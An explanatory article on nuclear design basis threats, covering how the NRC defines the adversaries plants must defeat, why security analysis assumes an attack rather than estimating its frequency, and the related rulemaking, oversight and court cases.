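# Design basis threats and why security regulation avoids probability targets for adversaries

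## What is a design basis threat?

A design basis threat (DBT) is an official description of the attackers that a protected facility must be able to defeat. Governments use DBTs mainly for nuclear power plants and for sites that hold the ingredients of nuclear weapons. A DBT covers the attackers' numbers, skills, weapons and means of arrival, as well as any help they have from insiders. It does not include an estimate of how often such attackers will attack.

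Nuclear regulators treat deliberate attacks differently from accidents. For accidents, engineers estimate how often something will go wrong each year, and regulators compare the estimate with a limit. For deliberate attacks, the regulator instead specifies an adversary, and the operator must show that its defences would defeat that adversary.

The usual US definition comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. Its public glossary entry, *Design-basis threat (DBT)*, defines a DBT as "a description of the type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary" that a security system has to protect against. An earlier version of the entry, *Design-basis threat* (2007), also explained that the term exists so that a licensee, meaning a company that holds an NRC licence, knows what its facility has to withstand. The Congressional Research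 Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* defines the DBT more bluntly as the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. Anything stronger is a beyond-design-basis threat, against which the operator need not plan a full defence.

### The elements of the US threat

The NRC has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The date belongs to the device and not to every item now in it. When the agency revised the rule after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for instance, it included provisions on coordinated groups of attackers, suicide attacks and cyber threats. The public text is section 73.1 of Title 10, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*. In the version in force in mid-July 2026, the attack on a reactor has these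 elements:

- The attackers may come as one group through one entrance, as several groups through several entrances, as groups together with lone individuals, or as individuals at separate points. They may use open violence, stealth or deception, including diversions.
- They are well trained, with military skills. They are willing to kill and to die, and they know enough about the plant to find the equipment that matters.
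- They carry automatic weapons with silencers and good long-range accuracy, along with explosives and incapacitating agents.
- Land and water vehicles bring them and their equipment close to the vital areas of the plant. Bombs in a land vehicle or a boat are separate items, and the attackers may time either one to coincide with an assault.
- They have inside help. An insider may only pass on information (the rule's word is "passive"), or may open doors, disable alarms and join in the violence ("active"). An internal threat also has its own entry, for the insider who acts without any outside force.
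- The last item is a cyber attack, with no further detail.

The public list omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs. Those details are in a separate, classified document available only to cleared staff at the licensees, according to *U.S. Design Basis Threat Requirements* (Varnado, 2011), which was written for trainees at Sandia National Laboratories, the US weapons laboratory that developed much of the method of nuclear site protection. The rule itself may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published on June 26, would revise the agency's security regulations to reduce the burden on licensees.

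The NRC writes the threat out twice, once for radiological sabotage and once for theft or diversion of material. Sabotage here means a deliberate act that could endanger the public through radiation. Theft concerns what the rule calls a formula quantity of special nuclear material, which Varnado defines by a sum:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final rule that followed the post-2001 review, generally applies the sabotage threat to power reactors and to fuel facilities that handle formula quantities. It applies the theft threat to those fuel facilities. Two kilograms of plutonium alone are enough to make a formula quantity.

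The lists of attackers for theft and sabotage are almost word for word the same, but the defenders have to prevent different events. *Risk-Based Decision Approaches for Safeguards and Security Management*, a 2006 Sandia presentation by Wyss, Darby and colleagues, distinguishes the two aims. To prevent theft, guards must keep the material on the site, so they succeed if they trap the thieves inside the fence. To prevent sabotage, they must stop the attackers from completing their task, which may take only minutes once the attackers reach the right equipment, so trapping them there could be too late.

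### How accident analysis works

Reactor engineers estimate the frequency of accidents with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Its principles go back to the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1975. *Methods for the Enhancement of Security Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Huning and Harrison, 2021), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, reduces the task to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

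The analyst begins with a list of starting events, such as a broken pipe or an earthquake, and gives each a frequency per year. Frequencies for failures inside the plant come from records of how often components break, and those for earthquakes and storms come from the region's history. The analyst then follows each starting event through the steps of the plant's response, such as a pump starting or an operator acting in time, and assigns a probability to success and failure at each step. The frequency of an accident sequence is the frequency of its starting event multiplied by the probabilities of the later failures.

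Suppose, in a hypothetical plant, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The main pumps then fail to start one time in 100, and when they fail, the backup pumps also fail one time in 100. The whole sequence has a frequency of 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or once in ten million years. Adding the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a damaged core gives the plant's total frequency of core damage, and a regulator can set a limit on that total.

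Wyss (2022), in *Risk Informed Management of Enterprise Security (RIMES)*, writes the accident equation as

R = F(I) × P(C|I) × C

where F(I) is the frequency of the initiating event, P(C|I) is the probability that this event leads to the consequence, and C is the size of the consequence. US licensing is leaning harder on this kind of analysis. In March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, an optional licensing route for commercial reactors, and Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that PRA is central to safety classification there, where under the older routes it was largely complementary.

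### The security equation

Security engineers use an equation of the same shape:

R = P(A) × (1 − P(E)) × C

Another Sandia paper, Biringer and Danneels's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, defines the terms. P(A) is the likelihood of the attack. P(E) is the probability that the security system is effective against it, so 1 − P(E) is the probability that the attackers succeed. C is the consequence of the loss, and R has the same units as C, such as lives or dollars.

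Huning and Harrison write P(E) as P(I) × P(N). P(I), the probability of interruption, is the probability that the defenders detect the attack early enough for the guards to arrive before the attackers finish. (The I does not refer to the initiating event in the accident equation.) P(N) is the probability that the guards, once there, neutralise the attackers. If each is 0.9, P(E) is 0.81, and the attackers succeed about one time in five.

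Interruption depends largely on timing. Once sensors have detected the intruders and a person has confirmed that the alarm is real, the guards must respond before the intruders can get through the remaining doors, walls and locks. Biringer and Danneels have the analyst draw all the paths an attacker could take to the target and use the P(E) of the most vulnerable one for the whole system. An accident analyst would instead add the paths together, each weighted by its frequency, but a security analyst uses the worst path because an intelligent attacker would look for it.

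Biringer and Danneels do estimate the remaining term, P(A), in a method meant for civilian infrastructure. The analyst asks whether a hostile group exists, whether it has the capability, whether it has a history or an intention of such attacks, and whether it is now targeting the site. The answers lead to a grade such as "very low" or "high". This grade is not a rate per year, and they treat it as a relative value for ranking threats.

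In DBT practice the analyst skips even this grading. Purvis, a Sandia engineer writing in about 1999, remarked that the probability of attack "is now assumed to be 1.0 in every case". Nobody meant by this that an attack was certain. The 1 is an instruction to suppose that the described attackers have come, and to ask what happens next. With P(A) at 1, the equation shrinks to

R = (1 − P(E)) × C

which security engineers call conditional risk. The regulator has largely dealt with C already, by choosing which kinds of facility must meet a DBT. What remains to regulate is P(E).

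The NRC requires licensees to defend against the DBT "with high assurance" but attaches no number to the phrase. Engineers still use numbers. In *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, Durán, Wyss and colleagues describe P(E) at the design basis threat as the most common performance metric for physical security systems. In *Advancing Nuclear Security*, Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025) have proposed a minimum P(E) that licensees could opt into.

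Nuclear security uses probabilities to assess whether defenders will detect an attacker, interrupt the attack and win the gunfight. Each is a conditional probability of success against a specified attacker who has already decided to attack, so the only missing term is the attack frequency.

A result that assumes an attack cannot be compared with an accident frequency to show which danger is greater, because it leaves out how often attacks occur. Suppose a site has a P(E) of 0.9 and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people (again, the numbers are invented). The expected loss is 100 lives per attack. That is one life a year if an attack comes once in 100 years, but one life a century if it comes once in 10,000 years. The annual risk differs by a factor of 100 even though the fences and guards are identical.

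A value of P(E) is also meaningful only for a specified attacker. Wyss, Darby and colleagues sketch it as a curve that falls as the attackers grow in number and capability, until they overwhelm the defence. The DBT fixes one point on that curve, so engineers can debate P(E) with the same opponent in mind and a regulator can hold different sites to the same test. Durán and colleagues report that P(E) measured at the DBT behaves in a strongly nonlinear way, so a good score there may be a poor guide to how the defence would perform against a slightly larger force.

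Sandia's own analysts have criticized this narrow focus. Wyss, Darby and colleagues argued that focusing on P(E) neglects the other parts of the equation, where the same money might reduce risk further. For example, police who notice a rehearsal or a weapons purchase may stop an attack long before it reaches the fence. Durán and colleagues add that analysts who study only the attack itself tend to look for remedies only there, and may overlook ways to deny an attacker the information needed for planning or to limit the damage afterwards. These are fair criticisms of how defenders spend money, but they do not show that anyone could estimate P(A) reliably, and the difficulty of doing so is the main reason for leaving it out.

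### Where the idea came from, and who else uses it

The name seems to be borrowed from reactor engineering. A design basis accident is one that designers assume will happen, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and that the plant must survive safely. Enercon's *Risk-Informed Physical Security* describes the DBT, like the design basis accident, as the condition to design for, without considering how often the challenge occurs. Enercon is an engineering consultancy making an analogy, so this doesn't prove who coined the term or why, but the two methods are clearly similar.

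Like security regulation, reactor safety regulation has a method that does not use frequencies, in which engineers pick a severe event and design for it. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) gave accident regulators a second method alongside the first. Security regulators kept to the first, even though WASH-1400, a PRA of reactor accidents, was four years old when the DBT entered the regulations.

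Burnett (1988), writing from inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Why a Design Basis Threat?*, recalls that the Commission had decided nuclear sites needed physical security but knew of no credible threat against which to design it. The staff therefore defined a hypothetical attacker, choosing its characteristics after studying past incidents and consulting experts on terrorism and crime. A security system built to stop that attacker would provide the level of protection the Commission wanted. On this account, the DBT began as a standard for judging defences rather than a prediction. The NRC still uses similar language, describing the sabotage version in its *Threat Assessment* as a "reasonable hypothetical threat".

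Other bodies also use or recommend DBTs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises its member states on nuclear security, and its *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* guidance says each state should base its requirements on a threat assessment or a DBT. The IAEA leaves the choice of attackers to the state. The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons complex and is outside the NRC's commercial licensing, has its own DBT. According to *Design Basis Threat*, from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), new requirements for weapons and weapons material date from after September 11, 2001. Outside the nuclear field, the Interagency Security Committee, which sets security standards for civilian federal buildings in the United States, maintains a DBT report for offices and courthouses.

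## Who decides which attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defeat?

In the United States, the five commissioners who head the NRC decide which attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. Their staff study what terrorists have done around the world and recommend which kinds of attackers to plan for. The commissioners then decide how much of that threat a company's private guards should have to defeat and how much to leave to the police and the armed forces.

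The NRC set the current US design basis threat in two steps. In April 2003 it ordered existing plants to defend against stronger attackers, whom it described in secret attachments to the orders. In March 2007 it published a final rule that put the general features of those attackers into its regulations. The NRC had therefore settled most questions about the attackers' numbers and weapons before it invited public comment.

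### From intelligence reports to an adversary

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has carried out threat reviews with intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979. It gathers no intelligence of its own. Its threat specialists read reports and secure databases supplied by the intelligence agencies, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency. Twice a year, the specialists normally send the commissioners a summary of the threat, with any changes they recommend.

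Real attacks prompted the main revisions. *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall and Thomas, 2009), a court ruling on the 2007 rule, traces this history. It dates the first version for reactors to 1977, which covered people with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. In 1994, after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and an intrusion at a nuclear plant, the NRC added a four-wheel-drive vehicle and a vehicle bomb to the threat. It issued the third version after the September 11 attacks.

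The staff have little evidence that bears directly on their question. Most terrorist attacks have taken place outside the United States, and intelligence about nuclear plants in particular is very limited. The staff must therefore decide whether a weapon that insurgents used in a civil war is relevant to a power plant in a peaceful country. In 1999 they began to develop a screening procedure for such decisions. They set aside any capability that is already in the DBT or that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each one that remains, GAO reported, they consider:

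- what kind of group has used it, and whether such groups operate in the United States;
- whether the group used it in a stable country or in one with an insurgency, since plotters in the United States would find it harder to organise and to stay hidden;
- how often groups have used it, and whether they can buy it on the open or the black market;
- what they used it against, and whether that target had guards comparable to those at a nuclear plant.

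The staff consider how common a weapon or tactic has been in past attacks when deciding whether to include it in the description, but they do not use this frequency to estimate how often anyone will attack a reactor.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used more formal statistics in choosing how many attackers to assume. It examined the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years and compared the results with its earlier analyses to see whether groups were growing or shrinking. It kept the few very large attacks in the data. It also studied terrorist manuals on how to assault a site and the few known attacks on protected facilities.

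Even counting the attackers required judgement. Nineteen hijackers carried out the September 11 attacks. One government report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four teams. The attacks could therefore be recorded as the work of one group of nineteen or of four groups of four or five. The NRC says it considered both.

An analysis of this kind measures only the size of attacking groups. Suppose 240 of 300 past attacks involved ten people or fewer (the numbers are invented). A defence built to stop ten attackers would then be large enough for 80 percent of those groups. If there had been 600 attacks with the same mix of sizes, the figure would still be 80 percent, although attacks would have been twice as common.

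The resulting number is secret, but the staff told GAO that it falls within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They had rejected a larger force because a larger cell would be more likely to be detected before it could attack. They also thought that several cells, organised like those of September 11, would not necessarily converge on one plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials had no information that contradicted these conclusions, but they stressed how uncertain the size of a future attack was.

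To describe the vehicle bomb, the staff looked at earlier bombings. The largest in the United States, at Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT. To decide what equipment each attacker would carry, they relied on staff and contractors with security experience, and weighed the value of more explosives against the loss of speed. They chose a boat bomb that could badly damage the structure through which a plant draws its cooling water, reasoning that a bigger bomb would add little to that damage.

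To develop the DBT, NRC staff consider tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for. Federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies then review and comment on the proposed threat. This grounds the DBT in evidence, but it also ties it to what terrorists have already done or are known to be planning. The NRC does not claim that the DBT describes the worst possible attack, reasoning that people can always imagine a worse one.

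### Congress's twelve factors

In August 2005 Congress stepped in. The Energy Policy Act required the NRC to begin revising its DBTs within 90 days, and it listed twelve factors that the agency had to consider. The final rule dealt with them as follows:

| Factor | What the NRC did |
|---|---|
| The events of September 11, 2001 | Added several groups, several entry points and attackers willing to kill or die |
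| Physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats | Added cyber attack; kept incapacitating agents from the old rule |
| Several coordinated teams with many members | Added multiple groups; kept the total number secret |
| Help from several employees | Removed the word "individual", so that more than one insider can take part |
| Suicide attacks | Put into words a level of commitment it had always assumed |
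| Attacks by water and air | Added boats and boat bombs; left out air attack |
| Large explosives and modern weapons | Loosened the wording of the weapons list; added the boat bomb |
| Attackers with detailed knowledge of the plant | Added knowledge of which equipment to attack |
| Long-lasting fires | Treated fire as a result of an attack, and dealt with it in separate orders |
| Attacks on shipments of spent fuel | Issued a separate order and planned a separate rule |
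| Emergency planning around the plant | Left it to existing programmes, with some improvements |
| Theft of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft |

The NRC read "consider" narrowly, to mean that it had to think about each factor but could still leave one out. Hall, who wrote the majority opinion, agreed. One of the factors was simply "the events of September 11", and she thought Congress could hardly have expected the agency to copy such a list into its rule without analysis.

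Public comments also had a modest influence. The NRC received 919 comments, and about 820 of them asked for barriers against aircraft, which it refused to require. In response to a request for protection against cyber attack, it added an explicit cyber threat to the final rule.

### What the public may know

The NRC calls the secret part of the DBT the "adversary characteristics documents". They contain classified material or "safeguards information", a legal category of security details that the agency may withhold.

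In its 2005 proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained how it had decided what to put in the public rule and what to keep in these documents. An attacker who knew how large a force and how large a bomb the guards had prepared for could plan to exceed them. But people who live near a plant have a stake in its security and a right to comment on the rules. The commission decided to publish the types of attack and withhold the sizes of the force and bombs.

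The NRC can update the DBT after a threat review by changing the secret documents, without amending the regulation, as long as the change stays within the scope of the public text, which is broad. The old rule referred to "several persons" and a "small group", but the NRC dropped both phrases from the 2007 rule because they were too subjective to be clear. The public text now gives no indication of the number of attackers, so the NRC could raise or lower it without the public learning of the change.

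Outsiders have occasionally learned of such decisions anyway. In January 2009, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the NRC's staff proposed adding capabilities to the secret part of the design basis threat. The commissioners split two to two, with one seat vacant, and the proposal failed. Someone who read only the public regulation would not have known about the proposal.

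Secrecy also gave some parties more access than others. While the public was commenting on the proposed rule, the NRC showed drafts of the secret documents to licensees at the request of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group. It also showed them to New Jersey and Illinois, and said that all the recipients had clearance and needed the information. Critics called the process a secret rulemaking. The industry complained that if the NRC could change the details outside the regulation, companies might face new burdens without a formal chance to object.

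The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the binding requirements were all in the public text and that the secret documents were only guidance. It added that people had managed to comment on attacker numbers, explosives and weapons without seeing the documents. They had, but they could not know whether their suggestions were above or below the existing level.

Nelson and Rosenbaum (2007) represented Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian group, in the court case against the rule. Their *Brief for Petitioners Public Citizen, Inc* noted that commenters had asked the NRC to confirm that plants had to defend against at least nineteen attackers, the number on September 11, rather than publish the exact figure. An attacker would learn much less from a minimum than from a precise figure. The NRC declined to give a minimum, so the public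 cannot tell whether the true number is close to nineteen or far below it.

Congress has some ways to check the DBT. GAO wrote a classified version of its 2006 audit that includes the details, and the NRC must send Congress a classified and a public report each year on its mock attacks. These reports let a few cleared officials examine the DBT, but voters and independent experts have to rely on those officials' word.

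### Where the operator's duty ends

The NRC sets the upper limit of the threat at the largest adversary that a private security force can "reasonably be expected to defend" against, and says the public rule represents that adversary.

In 1967, before the DBT existed, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, decided that operators did not have to protect nuclear plants against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The immediate worry was that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. A federal court upheld the rule the following year in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*. It accepted the agency's argument that it was impractical to build a civilian reactor to withstand the full range of modern weapons, and that the whole nation shares the risk of enemy attack.

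After September 11, several commenters asked whether al-Qaeda was an enemy of the United States under the 1967 rule. If it was, the rule might have excused plants from defending against the group whose attacks had prompted the revision of the design basis threat (DBT). Industry representatives argued that a DBT beyond what private guards could handle would conflict with the rule.

The NRC kept the two rules apart, holding that the DBT concerns what attackers can do, regardless of their nationality or sponsor. The DBT can also change. In 2005 Congress allowed the NRC to authorise more sophisticated weapons for plant guards, and the agency noted that better-equipped guards could reasonably face a stronger adversary. A change in the law on guards' weapons could therefore raise the DBT even if terrorists had become no more capable. This makes sense because the DBT divides work between companies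 and the government as well as describing a threat.

Commenters asked the NRC to define clearly where a company's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The agency answered that a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable, because it wanted everyone to use whatever resources they had to respond to an attack. It expected guards to keep fighting a force stronger than the DBT, though less effectively. Nelson and Rosenbaum criticised this answer as an admission that the defence would be inadequate against a larger force, combined with confidence that the guards would try their best.

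Some critics went further and argued that if private guards could not handle the real threat, the government should take over the job. The NRC said it had no authority to do this and saw no need for it. A federal force would create two chains of command inside a plant while operators were trying to keep the reactor safe. It would also require more than 7,000 new federal workers and might cost over $1 billion a year. The agency had reached the same view in a 1976 study for Congress, which found that federal guards would be no more effective than well-trained private ones.

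### Attack from the air

The most disputed use of this limit is the NRC's decision to leave air attack out of the DBT. Al-Qaeda had considered nuclear plants as targets in its original plan for September 11, and the NRC acknowledged that the threat from the air was real.

The NRC argued that to stop an aircraft in flight, a plant would need something like ground-based missiles, which belong to the armed forces. A guard would have very little time to identify a hostile plane and get permission to fire, and a missile might hit the surrounding community. The NRC preferred to rely on airport screening, reinforced cockpit doors, air marshals and military patrols.

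The NRC asked the companies to deal with the consequences of an aircraft crash. In February 2002 it ordered every plant to plan how it would respond if fire or explosion caused the loss of large areas of the site, using equipment the plant already had or could readily obtain. Inspectors later found large differences between plants, and the NRC issued further guidance and orders. Its detailed studies of a limited number of plants, which it has not released, found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect the public.

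The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a non-profit nuclear policy group, had proposed surrounding important plant buildings with a "beamhenge", a structure of steel beams and cables that would break up an incoming plane. The NRC's point about military weapons does not apply to a beamhenge, because it needs no missiles and no permission to fire. The agency instead rejected it by saying that existing measures already gave adequate protection.

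In June 2009 the NRC published a rule requiring the designer of a new plant to assess the effects of a large commercial aircraft hitting it. The design must keep the core cooled or the containment building intact, and it must protect the spent fuel. The Congressional Research Service explains that the NRC regarded this as an extra margin of safety, since an aircraft attack remained beyond the design basis threat. Existing reactors did not have to meet the standard. In December 2025 the NRC proposed to let the rule expire.

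### Cost and the 2009 court case

US law limits the reasons the NRC may give for setting a low DBT. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which does not have to remove all risk. In 1987 a federal appeals court held, in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate. It may consider cost only for measures beyond that level.

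When the NRC added the vehicle bomb to the DBT in 1994, it called this an extra measure beyond adequate protection and compared the costs with the benefits. In 2007 it said that it was redefining adequate protection and so could not weigh costs in setting the threat, though it allowed itself to compare the costs of different ways of meeting particular requirements.

Nelson and Rosenbaum argued that the NRC had considered cost anyway, through the word "reasonable". The NRC's only concrete example of an unreasonable demand was requiring guards to defeat attackers who could be stopped only with weapons that private guards may not own. That might explain the absence of anti-aircraft missiles, but it cannot explain a limit on the number of attackers, because a company can respond to a larger force by hiring more guards. The lawyers saw no reason other than expense to call hiring more guards unreasonable.

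The appeals court ruled for the NRC on July 24, 2009. The judges asked whether the agency had acted arbitrarily or against the law, not whether the DBT was high enough, and they gave its technical judgement considerable deference. Hall found that "reasonable" referred to practicality and to the division of work between companies and the government. On the number of guards, she suggested that a plant might have trouble finding room for a private "standing army".

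This is a weak answer to the lawyers' strongest point. Space and buildings for more guards also cost money, and Hall raised the problem only as a possibility, not as an NRC finding. Her argument about aircraft was more developed. Guards can fight people who arrive by truck or boat, but after a plane has struck there is nobody left to fight. She compared the plane to a missile, which the 1967 rule already excused companies from defending against.

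Thomas agreed with her about the "reasonable" standard and about secrecy, but he dissented on air attack. Several studies in the record, some commissioned by the NRC, had found that a crash could cause serious damage. The agency had neither rebutted nor mentioned these studies. Its own reassuring studies were secret, and it had not shown the judges even redacted versions. Thomas also saw no good reason to require barriers against truck bombs while refusing to consider barriers against planes.

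On the last point, Hall replied that the NRC had adopted the truck barriers as an extra measure, so their adoption did not prove that adequate protection required barriers against planes. That may be enough legally, but it leaves open Thomas's practical question of whether a barrier would prevent damage that emergency measures could only limit.

### Is the threat set too low?

The strongest independent evidence on this question is GAO's assessment of how the NRC revised the DBT in 2003. GAO called the process generally logical and well defined, and found that the final number of attackers matched the threat staff's recommendation. GAO was more critical of the choice of weapons.

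The staff had sent a draft to the nuclear industry and others for comment. In meetings, industry representatives objected to including certain weapons, arguing that defending against them would be prohibitively expensive or that only an enemy state would use them. The staff then dropped those weapons from their recommendations. They also considered a larger vehicle bomb but decided against it after receiving comments. The commissioners then removed two more weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against a US plant.

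NRC officials told GAO that the staff had changed their minds after further analysis of intelligence and of what was reasonable to require, not because the industry objected. GAO did not disprove this, but concluded that the process "created the appearance" of changes to suit the industry, because the same people assessed the threat and negotiated with the companies that would have to pay for the defence. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, security improvements since September 11 had cost more than $1.2 billion across all sites.

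Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the audit shocking in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* and said it detailed "inappropriate influence" by the industry. GAO's wording was more cautious, and the public version of its audit is better evidence of a conflict of roles than of a deliberate effort to weaken the design basis threat.

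GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private force can reasonably defend against. The NRC said it had already changed its procedures to separate threat analysis from contact with outside groups, but its officials resisted detailed criteria, which would reduce the commissioners' discretion. In 2007 the agency repeated that such criteria would be too restrictive. GAO's example of a possible criterion was the cost of defending against a particular capability, but the law forbids the NRC to consider cost when it sets adequate protection. The commissioners could still have used other criteria and explained, at least to cleared auditors, which legal or practical obstacle ruled out each weapon.

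Critics outside government have focused on the number of attackers and their weapons. The Committee to Bridge the Gap wanted plants to be able to defeat at least nineteen attackers, and other commenters wanted up to two dozen. The NRC justifies a smaller number by treating an attack by a single cell as the normal case and claiming that larger groups are easier to detect. The September 11 attacks are evidence against the claim about detection, because nobody stopped the nineteen hijackers beforehand. They are weaker evidence that nineteen people would attack one site, since the hijackers split up among four aircraft.

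The Congressional Research Service reports that critics fault the DBT for leaving out rocket-propelled grenades, which terrorists have used elsewhere. Critics also object that a plant is required to have only ten security personnel on duty. Industry representatives answer that more than 5,000 guards protect 65 sites, an average of about 75 per site. Those guards are spread over several shifts, so a site would have far fewer than 75 present when an attack began. The industry also relies on police and other outside forces to help if an attack overwhelms the guards.

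GAO has urged the NRC and the Energy Department to replace their separate DBTs with a common one. World Nuclear News' *GAO calls for standardized security at US nuclear sites* reports that both the NRC and the department's NNSA disagreed. The NRC's spokeswoman said the two agencies oversee different types of facility.

The NRC makes similar distinctions among its own licensees. It does not require research reactors to defend against either DBT, because most hold only small amounts of material that is hard to disperse. When the Catawba power plant received test fuel containing plutonium, the NRC exempted it from some of the rules against theft. Each fuel assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and thieves would have needed a large quantity of fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a weapon.

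These examples support different levels of protection for different sites, but they don't show that different terrorists would attack them, since the same group could choose a power plant or a weapons site. GAO's case for a common DBT would be strong if a DBT only estimated what terrorists can do, but the NRC's also reflects what a site contains and what the government expects a private company to do to protect it. Two agencies can therefore use the same intelligence and still require their guards to defeat different attackers.

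## Why does the rule give no frequency of attack?

The NRC gave its main reason in 1983, in a policy statement on safety goals for reactors. For accidents, it aimed to keep a reactor's chance of a large-scale core melt below one in 10,000 per year. It left sabotage out of the goals because, it wrote, there was then "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". Becker (1989) quoted these words when he reviewed the policy as a federal appeals judge. In the final goals of 1986, the NRC kept the exclusion and said that a plant's neighbours should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of their risk from all other accidents. A later NRC paper on updating the goals confirms that they cover accidents and not sabotage.

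Even for accidents, the numbers were aims rather than binding limits. In 1983 the NRC declined to write them into its regulations because it doubted that anyone could verify them with enough confidence. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had proposed a goal in 1980 of one large-scale fuel melt in 10,000 reactor-years, along with a separate limit on the chance that a melt would release a lot of radioactivity. The committee wanted the second limit because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it hard to show that melts would be much rarer than the goal.

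The NRC's position was also hard to reconcile with its promise, in the same 1983 statement, to keep the risk of sabotage at its "present, very low, level". It is unclear how the agency could call the risk very low without a basis for measuring it.

### What the courts made of it

Opponents of nuclear plants challenged the NRC under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, but does not dictate what they decide. In the three main cases, the judges had to decide whether the NRC could leave attacks out of an environmental study. The NRC argued that it could, partly because the risk was hard to measure. None of the cases was about adding an attack frequency to the design basis threat.

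The 1989 case, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, concerned a new plant 25 miles from Philadelphia. The NRC's staff had written that analyzing sabotage was "beyond the state of the art" of probabilistic risk assessment. They had also judged that any extra risk from sabotage fell within the uncertainties of their accident estimates. An NRC appeal board agreed, saying it knew of no principles for predicting an act of sabotage the way one can predict the next high tide.

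Limerick Ecology Action, a local citizens' group, replied with some data. Steven Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists counted at least eleven acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981, and argued that analysts could therefore assess the risk. The NRC's boards found this insufficient. Becker upheld them, largely because the group had not proposed a workable method. He contrasted its case with an earlier dispute over psychological stress near Three Mile Island. Opponents in that dispute had produced convincing evidence that stress could be measured, and the NRC's staff had conceded that others were already measuring it.

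Becker's ruling is narrow. He deferred to the agency on a technical question and found that its opponents had failed to cast serious doubt on its answer. He did not find that the risk of sabotage was impossible to measure, and he admitted that leaving that risk out raised "serious concerns".

Judge Scirica dissented on this point, accusing the NRC of treating "meaningful" as if it meant "quantifiable". He could find no law that let an agency ignore a risk because it had no number for it. In 1983 the NRC had itself recommended working through scenarios using expert judgement, either numerical or qualitative, for earthquakes, sabotage and multiple human errors, where data were scarce. Scirica also noted that the agency had cited no studies to support its claim that no method existed for assessing sabotage.

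His view prevailed in a different court 17 years later. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to store spent fuel in up to 140 casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California, and the NRC refused to consider a terrorist attack in its environmental review. It gave four reasons: an attack was too remote from the licensing decision, its likelihood could not be determined, NEPA did not require a worst-case analysis, and security secrets did not belong in a public process. Thomas (2006) rejected all four in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

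Thomas wrote that an agency can study the likely methods of attack, a site's weak points and the possible releases of radioactivity without knowing the probability of an attack, and that "precise quantification is therefore beside the point." The NRC was already doing this kind of work when it required plants to defend against a DBT.

Thomas also concluded from the DBT, less convincingly, that the NRC could not call attacks "remote and highly speculative" while making plants prepare for them. But a DBT assumes that the attackers have come, and a regulator can consistently require preparation for an event it considers very unlikely. He doubted that the risk was unquantifiable, citing the government's national terrorism alert system and a commercial index that offered probabilities for the next 12 months. Neither provides anything close to a rate of attack on one storage site in California.

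Pacific Gas and Electric asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Justice Department's *Pacific Gas Elec Co v San Luis Obispo Mothers Peace Opposition* lists among the questions whether the NRC must consider an attack even if the risk cannot be meaningfully quantified. The Court declined in 2007, which left the question open.

In 2009 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that had decided *Limerick*, sided with the NRC again. New Jersey wanted the agency to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing its licence for 20 years. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Roth (2009) rejected this demand for two independent reasons. She found no "reasonably close causal relationship" between renewing a licence and the effects of an attack. She also accepted that the NRC had already covered the subject by concluding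 that sabotage would do no more damage than a severe accident. New Jersey had offered no evidence against that conclusion and had not shown how a more meaningful analysis was possible.

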